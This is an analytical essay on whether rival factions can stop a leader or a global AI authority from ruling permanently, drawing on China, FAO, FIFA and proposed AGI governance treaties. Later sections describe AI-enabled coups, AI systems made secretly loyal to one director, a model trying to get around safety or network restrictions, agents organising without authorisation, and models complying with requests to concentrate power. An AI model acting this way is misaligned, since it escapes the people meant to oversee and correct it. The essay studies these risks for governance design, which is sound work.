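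China's leaders seemed to have learned from Mao's rule. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms, the top leaders made major decisions together, and by custom they retired at about 68. Svolik's 2012 book gives China as an example of regular, institutional changes of leader. In November 2012, Xi Jinping became the party's general secretary.

Xi's anti-corruption campaign punished many ordinary offenders and also removed powerful rivals, including Zhou Yongkang, a former head of domestic security. Xi also chaired new party groups that made policy on the economy, security and reform. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. The more powerful post of general secretary had never had a formal limit. In 2022 Xi took a third term in that post and filled the party's top committee with his associates, while the premier, Li Keqiang,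 left it at 67. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a general whom Xi had promoted to the second rank of the military command.

Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), argues that China's rules of succession never had much force of their own. They held while retired leaders and their followers were strong enough to insist on them, as Boix and Svolik's argument would lead us to expect. Xi's rule has not become permanent, since he was born in 1953 and will eventually face the succession problem. But collective leadership, which had lasted through two handovers and was widely considered settled, gave way within about ten years.

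Factional rivalry can eventually leave one leader in control. Rival leaders may keep each other from winning for decades, but they also learn to build followings and remove opponents, and the contest favors whoever does this best.

### Long reigns in international bodies

International organisations have no secret police, but some of their leaders have also stayed in office for many years by winning re-election. Edouard Saouma of Lebanon headed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for 18 years, from 1976 to 1993. His successor, Jacques Diouf of Senegal, served for another 18.

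Each FAO member has one vote in electing the Director-General, and no member has a veto. In Saouma's first year, the organisation created a programme that let him approve small projects at a government's request. He also appointed the heads of its new country offices. Critics said he used the projects and appointments to win votes, though many poorer countries valued help that came quickly. He won a third term in 1987, although the United States and several other large donors opposed him. Diouf won his third term unopposed in 2005.

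No UN Secretary-General, by contrast, has served for much more than ten years. When Kurt Waldheim sought a third term in 1981, China vetoed him repeatedly until he withdrew. A leader can win over a majority of small states with projects and posts, but winning over five rival great powers is much harder. Vetoes on reappointment are therefore a good protection against personal rule, provided the term ends when members can't agree. The FAO's members now limit the Director-General to two terms of four years, which they could do because the organisation had no means of coercing them.

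Sepp Blatter survived an open revolt at FIFA in 2002. His general secretary, Michel Zen-Ruffinen, accused him of financial misconduct, and 11 members of the executive committee filed a criminal complaint. The national associations re-elected Blatter by 139 votes to 56. Zen-Ruffinen left soon afterwards, and the committee members' complaint failed. Blatter ran unopposed in 2007, and in 2011 his only challenger withdrew a few days before the vote, while facing accusations of bribery.

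Pressure from outside prosecutors helped end Blatter's presidency of FIFA after his rivals had failed to remove him. On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of the United States. Two days later FIFA's members still re-elected Blatter, by 133 votes to 73 for his challenger. He announced on 2 June that he would step down, and FIFA's ethics committee suspended him only after Swiss prosecutors had opened a case against him in September. Swiss courts later acquitted him. Without pressure from governments and sponsors, he might well have finished another term. If an AI authority were dominant, there might be no prosecutor outside its reach to put similar pressure on its leader.

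FIFA then limited its presidents to three terms of four years. In December 2022 its council decided that the shortened first term of Blatter's successor, Gianni Infantino, did not count toward the limit, so he can stay until 2031.

### Signs that one faction is winning

No single sign is conclusive, and a popular leader may show one or two of them innocently. Several together should worry the members.

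- The leader influences the choice of the people who vote on his reappointment, as Stalin did through the secretariat.
- Defeated rivals go to prison or leave the organisation for good. In a healthy contest they keep a post from which they can try again.
- Elections have only one candidate, or challengers keep withdrawing because of investigations that the leader's own staff control.
- Decisions move from a board with fixed members to groups that the leader sets up and chairs himself.
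- He depends on people with no support of their own, whom he can easily replace. In the extreme case he needs no human supporters at all, because AI systems do their work.
- Nobody can name a plausible successor, or the only plausible one is his own choice.
- An attempt to remove him fails, and he gains new powers soon afterwards. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators' personal power tends to rise sharply and quickly after a failed coup, because the attempt gives them both a motive and an opportunity.
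- The members lengthen his term, or reinterpret the limit while he is in office.

If members revolt against a leader too early or too weakly, they can speed up what they wanted to prevent, but if they wait, they may lose the means to act. A fixed term is safer than a revolt because nobody has to organise the leader's removal or take the blame for it.

A leader will then try to change the end date. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of power, studies "autocoups", in which a sitting leader breaks the rules to stay in office. It finds that leaders who take power in an ordinary coup have shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than those who stage autocoups. A charter should therefore guard at least as carefully against a leader who overstays as against one who seizes the post.

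Under South Korea's constitution, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. An AI authority could adopt the same rule for its chief official and the heads of its main departments, so that no leader could benefit from an extension his own followers had voted for. Enforcing the rule would still require a court or a group of members strong enough to make a leader leave.

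## Work out what AI administration takes from each faction

A leader who refuses to leave when his term ends still needs people to work for him. Guards have to let him into the building, accountants have to pay the guards, and engineers have to keep the computers running. Factions restrain a leader mostly by withholding that kind of help, and AI administration could let him manage without it.

### Why rebellion from within could end

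*AGI and Lock-in* sorts coups and revolutions into those in which a state's essential supporters, such as its army, rebelled or stood aside, and those that succeeded despite the supporters' resistance. If AGI systems that shared the institution's goals did all the critical work, no essential supporters would be left to defect. Rebels could then win only by overpowering the institution, which would be implausible if it were much stronger than the population.

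Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders in Svolik's count. Many insiders are ministers and generals, whom AI might not replace. But a general who wants to remove a president needs soldiers who will follow him.

If AI filled every essential role, people could no longer do much harm to a dominant institution through inaction and would have to attack it instead. Inaction includes strikes, resignations, slow paperwork, unanswered calls and most of what a department does to obstruct its chief.

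Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A leader who replaced his soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their support. He could later also replace the allies who had helped him, so his winning coalition might shrink to little more than himself.

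AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, adds that a leader who needs human helpers must give them an ideology or a plausible excuse to rally behind, which limits how openly he can grab power. Davidson also mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers handed power back because discontent had spread through society. The country could not function well without the cooperation of people outside the army, whom sufficiently capable AI might have replaced.

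AI staff would also behave more uniformly than human staff. Suppose 200 officials have to know about a director's unlawful order, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling the board. The board then has about a 98 percent chance of hearing about it. If 200 copies of one AI system did the same work, they might all report the order or all keep quiet, and the board's chance of hearing about it might be only 2 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because officials influence one another and copies would see different parts of the work. Uniformity could also help the board, since copies with firm instructions to report unlawful orders might be better informants than frightened officials.

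### What each faction would lose

The table below assumes AI systems that can do nearly all of an authority's work.

| Means of obstruction | Who has it | Would AI staff remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing work | Officials | Yes, unless the systems' instructions tell them to refuse |
| Delaying | Officials | Yes, with the same exception |
| Leaking | Officials | Mostly, though people who still see the records can leak them |
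| Withholding expertise | Officials, and states that lend specialists | Yes, once the systems know as much |
| Removing a leader | Board members and senior officials | Partly: the board can still vote, but the systems must accept the result |
| Voting | Member states | No, if the systems accept the result |
| Withholding money | Member states | No, unless the authority earns its own income |
| Hosting or cutting off hardware | States with data centres, chip factories or power stations | No, unless the authority has enough capacity elsewhere |
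| Leaving | Member states | No, unless the authority can coerce states that leave |
| Using force | Member states | No, unless the authority is stronger |

Bureaucratic divisions would lose the most, because almost all their power comes from the authority needing their work. A regional director with a thousand AI workers could still obstruct headquarters if the workers followed his instructions, but he would have little power if they followed headquarters instead.

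AI administration would also weaken personal factions. An authority with few human staff would have few posts for a rival to promise his followers, and officials without subordinates or control of the files could do little to help him. The sitting leader would also need fewer followers, so his allies would lose much of their power over him.

National blocs would keep most of their means of resisting the authority, but they would lose the compatriots on its staff who might have warned them of trouble. How well the remaining means worked would depend on the authority's strength. For example, a threat to withhold dues works only if the authority needs the money. Forethought compares AI revenue to the oil wealth that lets some governments neglect their taxpayers.

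Suppose five blocs each host a fifth of an authority's computers. If essential work needs more than four-fifths of the total capacity, any one bloc can stop it by cutting off its share. If the work needs only two-fifths, four blocs have to act together. Engineers add spare capacity to protect against breakdowns, but it would also remove each bloc's power to stop the work alone. A bloc that relies on hosting for its influence should ask how long the authority could run without that bloc's data centres.

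AI staff could also let the authority do more with the powers it already has. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A charter might allow inspection of any large computer facility, and a bloc might accept this knowing that the authority's 300 inspectors could visit only a few. With AI inspectors, the authority could watch every facility all the time without any change to the charter. The members should therefore judge a power by what the authority could do with it if it had unlimited staff.

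An authority should replace its auditors, judges and computer-security officers with AI last, even if their work is easy to automate. Forethought is especially worried about loyal AI systems replacing the staff of bodies that are supposed to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

### Whose instructions would the systems follow?

If the systems follow one director, he gains nearly everything the officials lose. The charter may still limit his term and let the board dismiss him, but the board's decisions would have no effect inside the authority if the systems kept following his orders.

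This could happen without a plot. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there would be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But a leader has legitimate authority and can reasonably ask that the systems follow his instructions. Rules for conflicts between an order and the law are also hard to write, and in a crisis the people in charge may deploy the systems before anyone has settled those rules.

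A board that instructs the systems by majority vote is a better check on the director, provided he cannot issue orders in its name, but it gives the minority much less protection. In a human secretariat, officials from the losing states might delay an order aimed at their own countries or warn their governments. With AI staff, three of the five blocs could use the whole organisation against the other two. They might also change the systems' instructions so that the losing blocs could never join a new majority.

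Joint authorisation makes this harder. Suppose five blocs own a project whose systems act on an order only when four blocs approve it. Any two blocs can then block an order, and any four can capture the project by using its systems against the fifth. If the rule required only three approvals, three blocs could do either. If it required all five, one bloc could block every order, but no group could use the systems against another member. Each additional approval required raises the number of blocs needed for capture by one and lowers the number needed to block an order by one.

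These figures assume that the blocs are independent. If four of the five were close allies, they would have control from the first day, and the fifth bloc's seat would protect it only while it could persuade one of them to object.

The rule for expelling members could also undo the protection. Suppose there are five blocs, and every decision, including an expulsion, needs the approval of all members but one. Once four blocs have expelled the fifth, three of the remaining four can expel another, then two of the remaining three can do the same, and finally either of the last two can expel the other. If the charter instead always requires four approvals, the four blocs left after the first expulsion each have a veto, so none of them can be expelled without its own consent.

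As with other vetoes, the default rule determines whether two blocking blocs keep the last approved order in force or end it.

Forethought also suggests an emergency off-switch for autonomous weapons, which people would control directly and which wouldn't rely on the AI's judgement. If each of five blocs had such a switch for the whole authority, any one could shut it down to win a concession. If each bloc independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the switch would be used in about 23 percent of years. Requiring two blocs to act together would reduce that to about 2 percent. Under a four-of-five rule, two blocs can already stop new orders, so a two-bloc switch would also let them stop work in progress.

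The fourth arrangement gives each bloc a separate AI system. For example, five sets of AI inspectors could examine the same laboratory and compare their reports. No single director or majority could instruct them all, and one bloc's system might catch errors or dishonesty in another's. But work would be duplicated, and more people would have access to trade secrets. If each system also controlled weapons, the authority would amount to five rival armies united only in name.

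Separate systems are also less independent if they have a common source. Forethought argues that buying from several military suppliers offers little protection if they all use AI from the same project. The danger is greatest when a multilateral project has a large lead, because its members might need the project's own AI to check the systems it builds. Each bloc would therefore need to be able to build, or at least inspect, a system itself.

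### What today's models do when someone asks for power

AI systems could not yet replace the staff of a large authority. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 5 in July judges the model "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The political scientist Andrew Hall writes in *The Dictatorship Eval* that governments are bringing AI into decisions at every level, but he does not measure how much of the work it does. Forethought's account of governments run by loyal AI is a forecast. The evidence is better on what models do when asked to help concentrate power.

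In March 2026 Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five complied nearly every time when the request was a routine programming task and only the surrounding code showed its authoritarian purpose.

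The programming result matters more for administration, because most official work consists of small tasks. A human clerk who repairs a database may notice that it lists dissidents and tell somebody. The models rarely objected to such work, although a few flagged a concern. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human ratings, so the exact percentages are provisional.

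*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with requests that mentioned no illegal or harmful means. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of those to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 percent of those to take power from someone else. For requests to take power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would.

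All 24 models refused power grabs most often, which is mildly reassuring. The average refusal rate for power grabs was 6 percentage points higher than the sum of the rates for gaining power and reducing someone else's power. Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models oppose the entrenchment of power. But the models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests, which shifted nobody's power, so general caution probably explains part of the difference between models.

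Even for a whole society, the models gave at least some help more than half the time. Some of that help may have been appropriate, because the requests named no improper means. The test ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made refusal less common. The test also recorded only the first answer, so a persistent user might do better than the results suggest. If each attempt independently had a 41 percent chance of refusal, only about 3 percent of users who tried four times would be refused every time.

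Blocs that share one system would want to know whether it favours any of them. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused slightly less often when asked to help reduce the power of people on the American side than of people on the Chinese side. The gap was at most 1.7 percentage points in the raw refusal rates, and it was in the same direction in American and Chinese models, so a bloc that insists on a system from its own country may not get one that favours it. Individual models also refused more often in some languages than in others, so an authority should test its systems in every language its officials use.

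The requester's identity made a larger difference. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusing a request to shift power roughly doubled. In an automated authority, many orders would pass from one AI system to another, so this reluctance might act as an internal check. But a system told to accept instructions from its AI supervisor might behave differently.

An authority's members need AI systems that they can stop but that no single official can misuse. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) sorted twelve models by whether users could exploit them and whether users could stop them. Users could do both with seven of the models. Only two models, both from Anthropic, could be stopped but not exploited.

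Training can improve such results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than earlier versions. Anthropic says Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested. These are the company's own figures. A model may also do better on a test it has trained on than on unfamiliar requests, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

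None of these tests shows what the people who control a model could do with it. Anthropic's document mentions that the company uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, during development. Hall argues that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, so limits on them have to lie outside the model. The director of an authority that built its own AI might also be able to get around its guardrails.

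AI staff might also fail to obey anyone consistently. Anthropic's monitoring found Opus 5 trying to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. The company says the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal. If an authority's systems produced ten million responses a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean a thousand attempts daily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had organised among themselves without authorisation, so AI staff would not necessarily all work toward the same end.

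### A bargain that its makers cannot break

Evenly matched factions could also work together to make an authority permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with serious disagreements could design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise.

AI administration could solve what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose blocs A and B are equally strong and share control of an AI project equally, but both expect A to be three times as strong as B in twenty years. A promises to keep the equal split, but B has little reason to believe this because A will later be able to demand three-quarters. B may therefore prefer to fight now, while the odds are even. B could safely keep the peace if the equal split were enforced by an AI system that neither bloc could overrule.

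B would gladly sign such an agreement. A could expect to win another quarter of the total later, so it would probably ask for more than half now. But it might accept less than three-quarters to avoid a war it could lose. Blocs that don't know whether they will rise or decline have an especially good reason to sign, since the agreement insures them against decline.

A bargain among five governments over the leading AI project could satisfy all five and still be bad for the world, because people outside the agreement might have no say in it. Nearly 190 other countries would have to live with the result, and so would later generations in the five countries themselves.

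The amendment rule would determine how much this mattered. If nobody could change the bargain, its drafting mistakes would last as long as the systems did. If all five governments had to agree, they would be in Scharpf's joint-decision trap, and they would have less chance of escape because an AI enforcer might not let them quietly neglect terms they disliked, the way some of Iraq's neighbours neglected the UN embargo. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests leaving a few routes to change open, such as democratic voting. For an authority, this could mean a vote in a wider assembly whose result would bind the systems.

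Suppose the twenty years pass and A becomes three times as strong as B. Under an ordinary treaty, A would demand new terms or threaten to leave. If the AI enforcer is stronger than A, the old split survives even though it no longer reflects the balance of power. If the enforcer is weaker than A, A can break the agreement, and B has gained nothing by giving up its chance to fight on equal terms. The arrangement therefore works only if the enforcer can overpower every bloc it might have to restrain. But member states would then lose the means of obstruction that they would otherwise keep under an AI staff.

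The bargain might also not cover new situations. If it divided computing power equally, for example, it might have no terms for a later invention that made most existing computers worthless. Somebody would have to decide what the blocs would have wanted, and the obvious candidate is the AI system itself. Like the European Court, it could gain authority by interpreting the agreement, but unlike the Court, it might also enforce its interpretations.

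The authority could become permanent without its founders intending it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a dominant group might secure a few decades of stability, then extend it as technology improved and its members grew surer of what they wanted. AGI could speed up political and military change so much that leaders would want strong protection just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had set up central enforcement, extending the agreement might take little extra effort.

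This possibility weakens the reply, because a frozen compromise could give the authority a single, stable set of goals without any faction winning. More division could even make such a compromise more attractive, because rivals who distrust one another have more use for an enforcer.

The idea is speculative, and *AGI and Lock-in* treats agreement among rivals as a bigger obstacle than cost. Each bloc would have to be sure that the system followed the agreed compromise and gave its builder no advantage. Governments are a long way from trusting a shared system with an army. In 2026 they could not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The danger would grow if methods for checking an AI system's goals improved faster than political control over it.

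### Could the factions keep their strength?

Defenders of the reply can point out that AI would help every faction. A small state that cannot afford fifty specialists could use AI to read the authority's accounts, test its safety claims and draft amendments. Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities with auditors, legislators and other independent groups so that access isn't limited to a small circle.

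AI analysis helps the factions if their systems are about as good as the authority's. Forethought notes that AI companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and that a delay of months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research. A bloc's access to last year's model might then be of little use. Better analysis also doesn't replace lost leverage. A government might discover a breach within minutes and still have nobody inside the authority who could refuse to take part in it.

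Another reply is that automation would need the blocs' consent. They could refuse to replace the staff, or insist on joint control of the systems. This protection is strong before the authority exists, when none of the founders knows who will end up in charge. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support limits at that stage. That reason weakens once one bloc or official expects to control the systems.

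Consent is also less reliable than it sounds, because the officials who would lose most from automation have no vote on the board. The governments that vote would keep most of their own ways to obstruct the authority, at least at first, and would save on salaries. A board that had to cut posts, as the UN did for 2026, could easily treat automation as a budget measure. If the board automated ten departments one at a time, it might never vote on whether the authority should run without human staff.

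The charter could force that vote by setting a minimum number of human staff in the departments that handle money, security and coercion, and by requiring as much consent to go below that minimum as to amend the charter. The staff would need real work and access to the systems, because officials who only watched a screen could not stop anything.

The most promising reply is to make AI systems follow the law over their leaders. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security rules. It also suggests that several officials should have to approve military orders and that a court should be able to veto unlawful ones. In an AI authority, this could replace the conscience of human officials with a more dependable check. If the director gave an unlawful order, every copy would refuse it, without the fear of losing a job that can make human officials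 comply.

But a power struggle is often a dispute about what the law is. Two people may both claim to be the lawful director, each with a plausible reading of the charter. If the systems decide for themselves, they become the highest court. If they accept the director's reading, the rule no longer restrains him. A charter should name a court whose ruling the systems must follow and protect that court's appointments from the executive. Until the court rules, the systems could continue routine work but suspend coercion. Every system would have to do this, because a loyal minority can prevail if the rest merely stand aside, as Davidson says in the AXRP interview.

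A leader might also avoid breaking the law by changing it first. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report in *Blind Refusal* that models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or were imposed by an illegitimate authority. AI staff with this habit would resist a director who violated a sound charter. But if he had first obtained an amendment that made his post permanent, they might resist the people trying to remove him. Training AI systems to follow the law therefore protects the members only as well as the rules for changing the law do.

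The members would also have to make sure that nobody secretly changed the systems. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training, storing it in several safe places and checking regularly that the model still matches it. Each bloc could keep a copy of the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not show whether the original model was sound, so the blocs would have to inspect the training first. It also would not cover later orders to the model, so the blocs would need their own access to the record of those orders. With all these checks, a director would find it much harder to replace the systems' instructions without at least one bloc finding out.

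## Judge three designs for a global AI authority

Discovering a takeover helps a bloc only if the bloc can still respond. Whether an authority becomes permanent therefore depends on how long its opponents stay strong enough to disrupt it.

### A constant danger and a fading one

If an arrangement has a constant hazard h, meaning the same chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T. At a hazard of 1 percent, it has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, and at 0.1 percent, about 693 years. As long as the hazard stays constant and above zero, the arrangement will eventually end.

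If the hazard keeps falling, the authority may never end. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The authority then has an 82 percent chance of surviving its first decade and a 68 percent chance of surviving fifty years. After fifty years the hazard is so low that the authority's overall chance of lasting forever is still about 67 percent.

The table gives an authority's chance of survival under five patterns. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the hazard of an institution that has never existed.

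| Yearly hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% throughout | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2%, halving every ten years to a floor of 0.1% | 64% | 26% | Practically zero |
| 2% for ten years, then halving each time the authority's age doubles | 52% | 33% | 8% |
| 2%, halving every ten years without end | 67% | 67% | 67% |

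An authority can last forever only if its yearly hazards over all future time add up to a finite total. In the last row, they add up to 40 percentage points. In the row above, the total grows without limit, so the authority is certain to end, but probably not soon enough to help anyone now alive.

The reply depends on the floor in the third row. If factions always have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bringing the authority down, it can't be permanent, but it could still last several centuries. If that chance quickly falls towards zero, factions do little to rule out either a long reign or a permanent one.

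Factions could lose their ability to disrupt the authority without anybody planning it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values might become fixed by default once new inventions stopped upsetting the balance of power, people stopped dying of old age, and AI systems could be given any goal easily and reliably. Anyone judging a design should therefore ask which faction could still disrupt the authority in fifty years, and by what means.

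LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The three designs below differ mainly in who owns the AI and who does the work.

### A treaty agency with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wants governments to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a draft treaty that borrows from the IAEA's statute and several arms-control agreements. The treaty would forbid the largest training runs, require monitoring of all sizeable clusters of AI chips and restrict some research. A technical agency would carry out inspections under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

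The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a budget, a new Director-General or a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must also both approve permitted training runs above a certain size. Other signatories get no veto unless the Council admits them.

The default rule is that the ban continues. A conference reviews the treaty every three years, but a fundamental change needs the consent of both Council members, so either can use Caron's reverse veto to preserve a ban that the other wants to end. A country may leave after twelve months' notice, during which the agency and the Council may make sure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. If enforced, this makes leaving nearly useless to a country that wants to build superintelligence, but the United States or China could refuse to cooperate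 because each would still have its own army.

The staff's mixed loyalties would be an advantage here. The Council appoints the Director-General, but representatives of the signatories staff the division that controls research, and both great powers use their own intelligence services to check compliance. If the Director-General concealed something, Washington and Beijing would each have a fair chance of finding out. He can change key technical limits by himself in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto his agency's decisions. It is hard to see how he could establish personal rule while his staff remained human and the agency owned no powerful AI.

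Smaller states keep much less. They could enforce the rules badly, but the treaty allows sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the proposal, that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. The most likely pathway is probably an understanding between the two Council members. They could quarrel over trade or Taiwan and still find that joint control of AI suited them both, and nobody else could overrule them.

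The reply is strong against the danger that this agency or its head would escape control. With two hostile great powers that have their own weapons, the chance of the agency ending in any given year should stay above some minimum for decades. The reply is much weaker against a permanent ban or a permanent partnership between the two powers. The verdict would change if one power fell so far behind that leaving was no longer a realistic option, because the other would then hold the only effective veto.

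### A joint project with an interim charter

The second design would build AGI instead of forbidding it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they are essential to the chip supply chain. The members would stop training leading models outside the project. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong but gives them so that others can criticise them.

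Each country's votes match its share in the project. The United States has 52 percent, so it can decide ordinary questions alone and block any proposal. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan deliberately limits the allies' influence to a few decisions, which makes it easier for the United States to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

Those few decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, and amending the treaty. The main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders can block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the condition about founders, which could undo this protection. The United States holds 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them,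 and 10 percent is reserved for countries that obey the rules. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to other members, including companies, which get no vote. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to amend the treaty by itself.

Appointing the project's head is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could presumably do that alone too. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Most of the people who understood the systems would then work for an American employer. An American president who wanted to capture the project would start with a majority of the votes, half of the data centres in his own country and a largely American workforce.

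Forethought proposes physical checks against this danger. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and decrypting them would take the consent of two-thirds. These checks are stronger than votes, but they have gaps. A switch on American soil works only if the building's guards let it work. And once six founders have agreed to decrypt a model so that it can run, someone may be able to copy it.

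Voting shares would be fixed because one vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest. After AGI, a country might do this quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time. Their holders would also have a privilege to defend, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do.

The interim charter is supposed to address this. The draft calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI has arrived. The draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline.

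### What Intelsat did with its interim agreement

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Under the 1964 agreement the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The agreement's text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, that the United States could not make alone. These needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points more, which in practice meant some European support. The governing committee also couldn't hold a valid meeting unless members with 8.5 points attended besides the United States.

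The same text set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent arrangements but kept the interim agreement in force until they replaced it. This gave the United States good reason to take its time, since its negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible.

The members nevertheless replaced them, about three years late. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent and, after a transition, ended an American company's management of the satellites. This is real evidence for the reply, because a dominant member gave up its majority roughly on schedule even though the default rule favoured it.

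Intelsat operated under favourable conditions, however. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. Any member could leave on three months' notice. Intelsat needed countries to build ground stations or let others build them, and it couldn't use communications satellites to force a government to do anything. Later, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

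Forethought acknowledges that AGI might widen the United States' lead during the interim period, and that the United States may then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The allies' main leverage could shrink at the same time. The United States now depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best chips, but Forethought notes that this could change once the country has its own chip industry or owns enough chips to develop AGI.

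The reply therefore holds in the project's early years but weakens with each year the project succeeds. The founders would have to renegotiate just when the allies' votes, chips and switches mattered least. The verdict depends on whether the allies could still stop the project when the interim charter expires. If they could, and if the charter ended the project's coercive powers then unless there was a new agreement, the design would be much safer than it would be under Intelsat's text.

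### Are several governments safer than one?

Forethought claims that if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It also expects each government to demand checks because it fears the others. Forethought supports the first claim with a deliberately simple model. If each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions, a project under one government has a 20 percent risk. If four governments would have to conspire, and their leaders are independent, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

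The same note gives a reason for doubt. If a single government were about to build AGI, other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment until they got access to the model. Forethought says these tactics would be less likely to work against a consortium, which would be stronger, might include the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies outside.

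Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders would defeat half of all attempts at autocracy by a single government, but none by a consortium. The risk from the government acting alone is then 10 percent. The consortium's risk is 0.16 percent if four governments must conspire, so it is far safer even without an outside check. If a war scare or similar shock moved all four leaders together in one case out of ten, the consortium's risk would rise to about 2 percent, still well below 10 percent.

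But if its largest member can capture it alone, the consortium's risk is 20 percent, twice that of the government acting by itself. The allies would have traded their outside leverage for seats that didn't let them block anything. Forethought's voting rules come uncomfortably close to putting allies in this position for ordinary decisions, which is why the switches, the divided weights and the missing condition in the draft treaty matter so much.

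The simple model leaves out another drawback because it considers how an autocracy could begin but not how it could end. A consortium with real internal vetoes is harder to capture, but anyone who did capture it would have fewer outside rivals to remove him. Forethought's claim is right about the chance that autocracy begins, but it barely addresses how long autocracy would last.

Forethought tentatively prefers the international project to the other feasible options, but worries that the project could concentrate power more and make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies. Its report on AI-enabled coups advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

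### The same project under an AI administration

Suppose the joint project replaces nearly all its staff with AI systems that take instructions from one director. The charter, the votes and the interim deadline stay the same, and the founders can still formally block the same decisions.

The default has changed in practice, though, because AI systems keep running until someone with access stops them. If the interim charter expired during a dispute, the director could declare himself a caretaker and stay in charge with the systems still running.

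He would also have a way to win that no earlier official had. Forethought describes how the head of an AI project could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The loyalty would be very hard to detect, especially for inspectors whose own tools were far less capable. A founder might keep every seat, vote and copy of the rules while the systems carrying out the board's decisions obeyed someone else.

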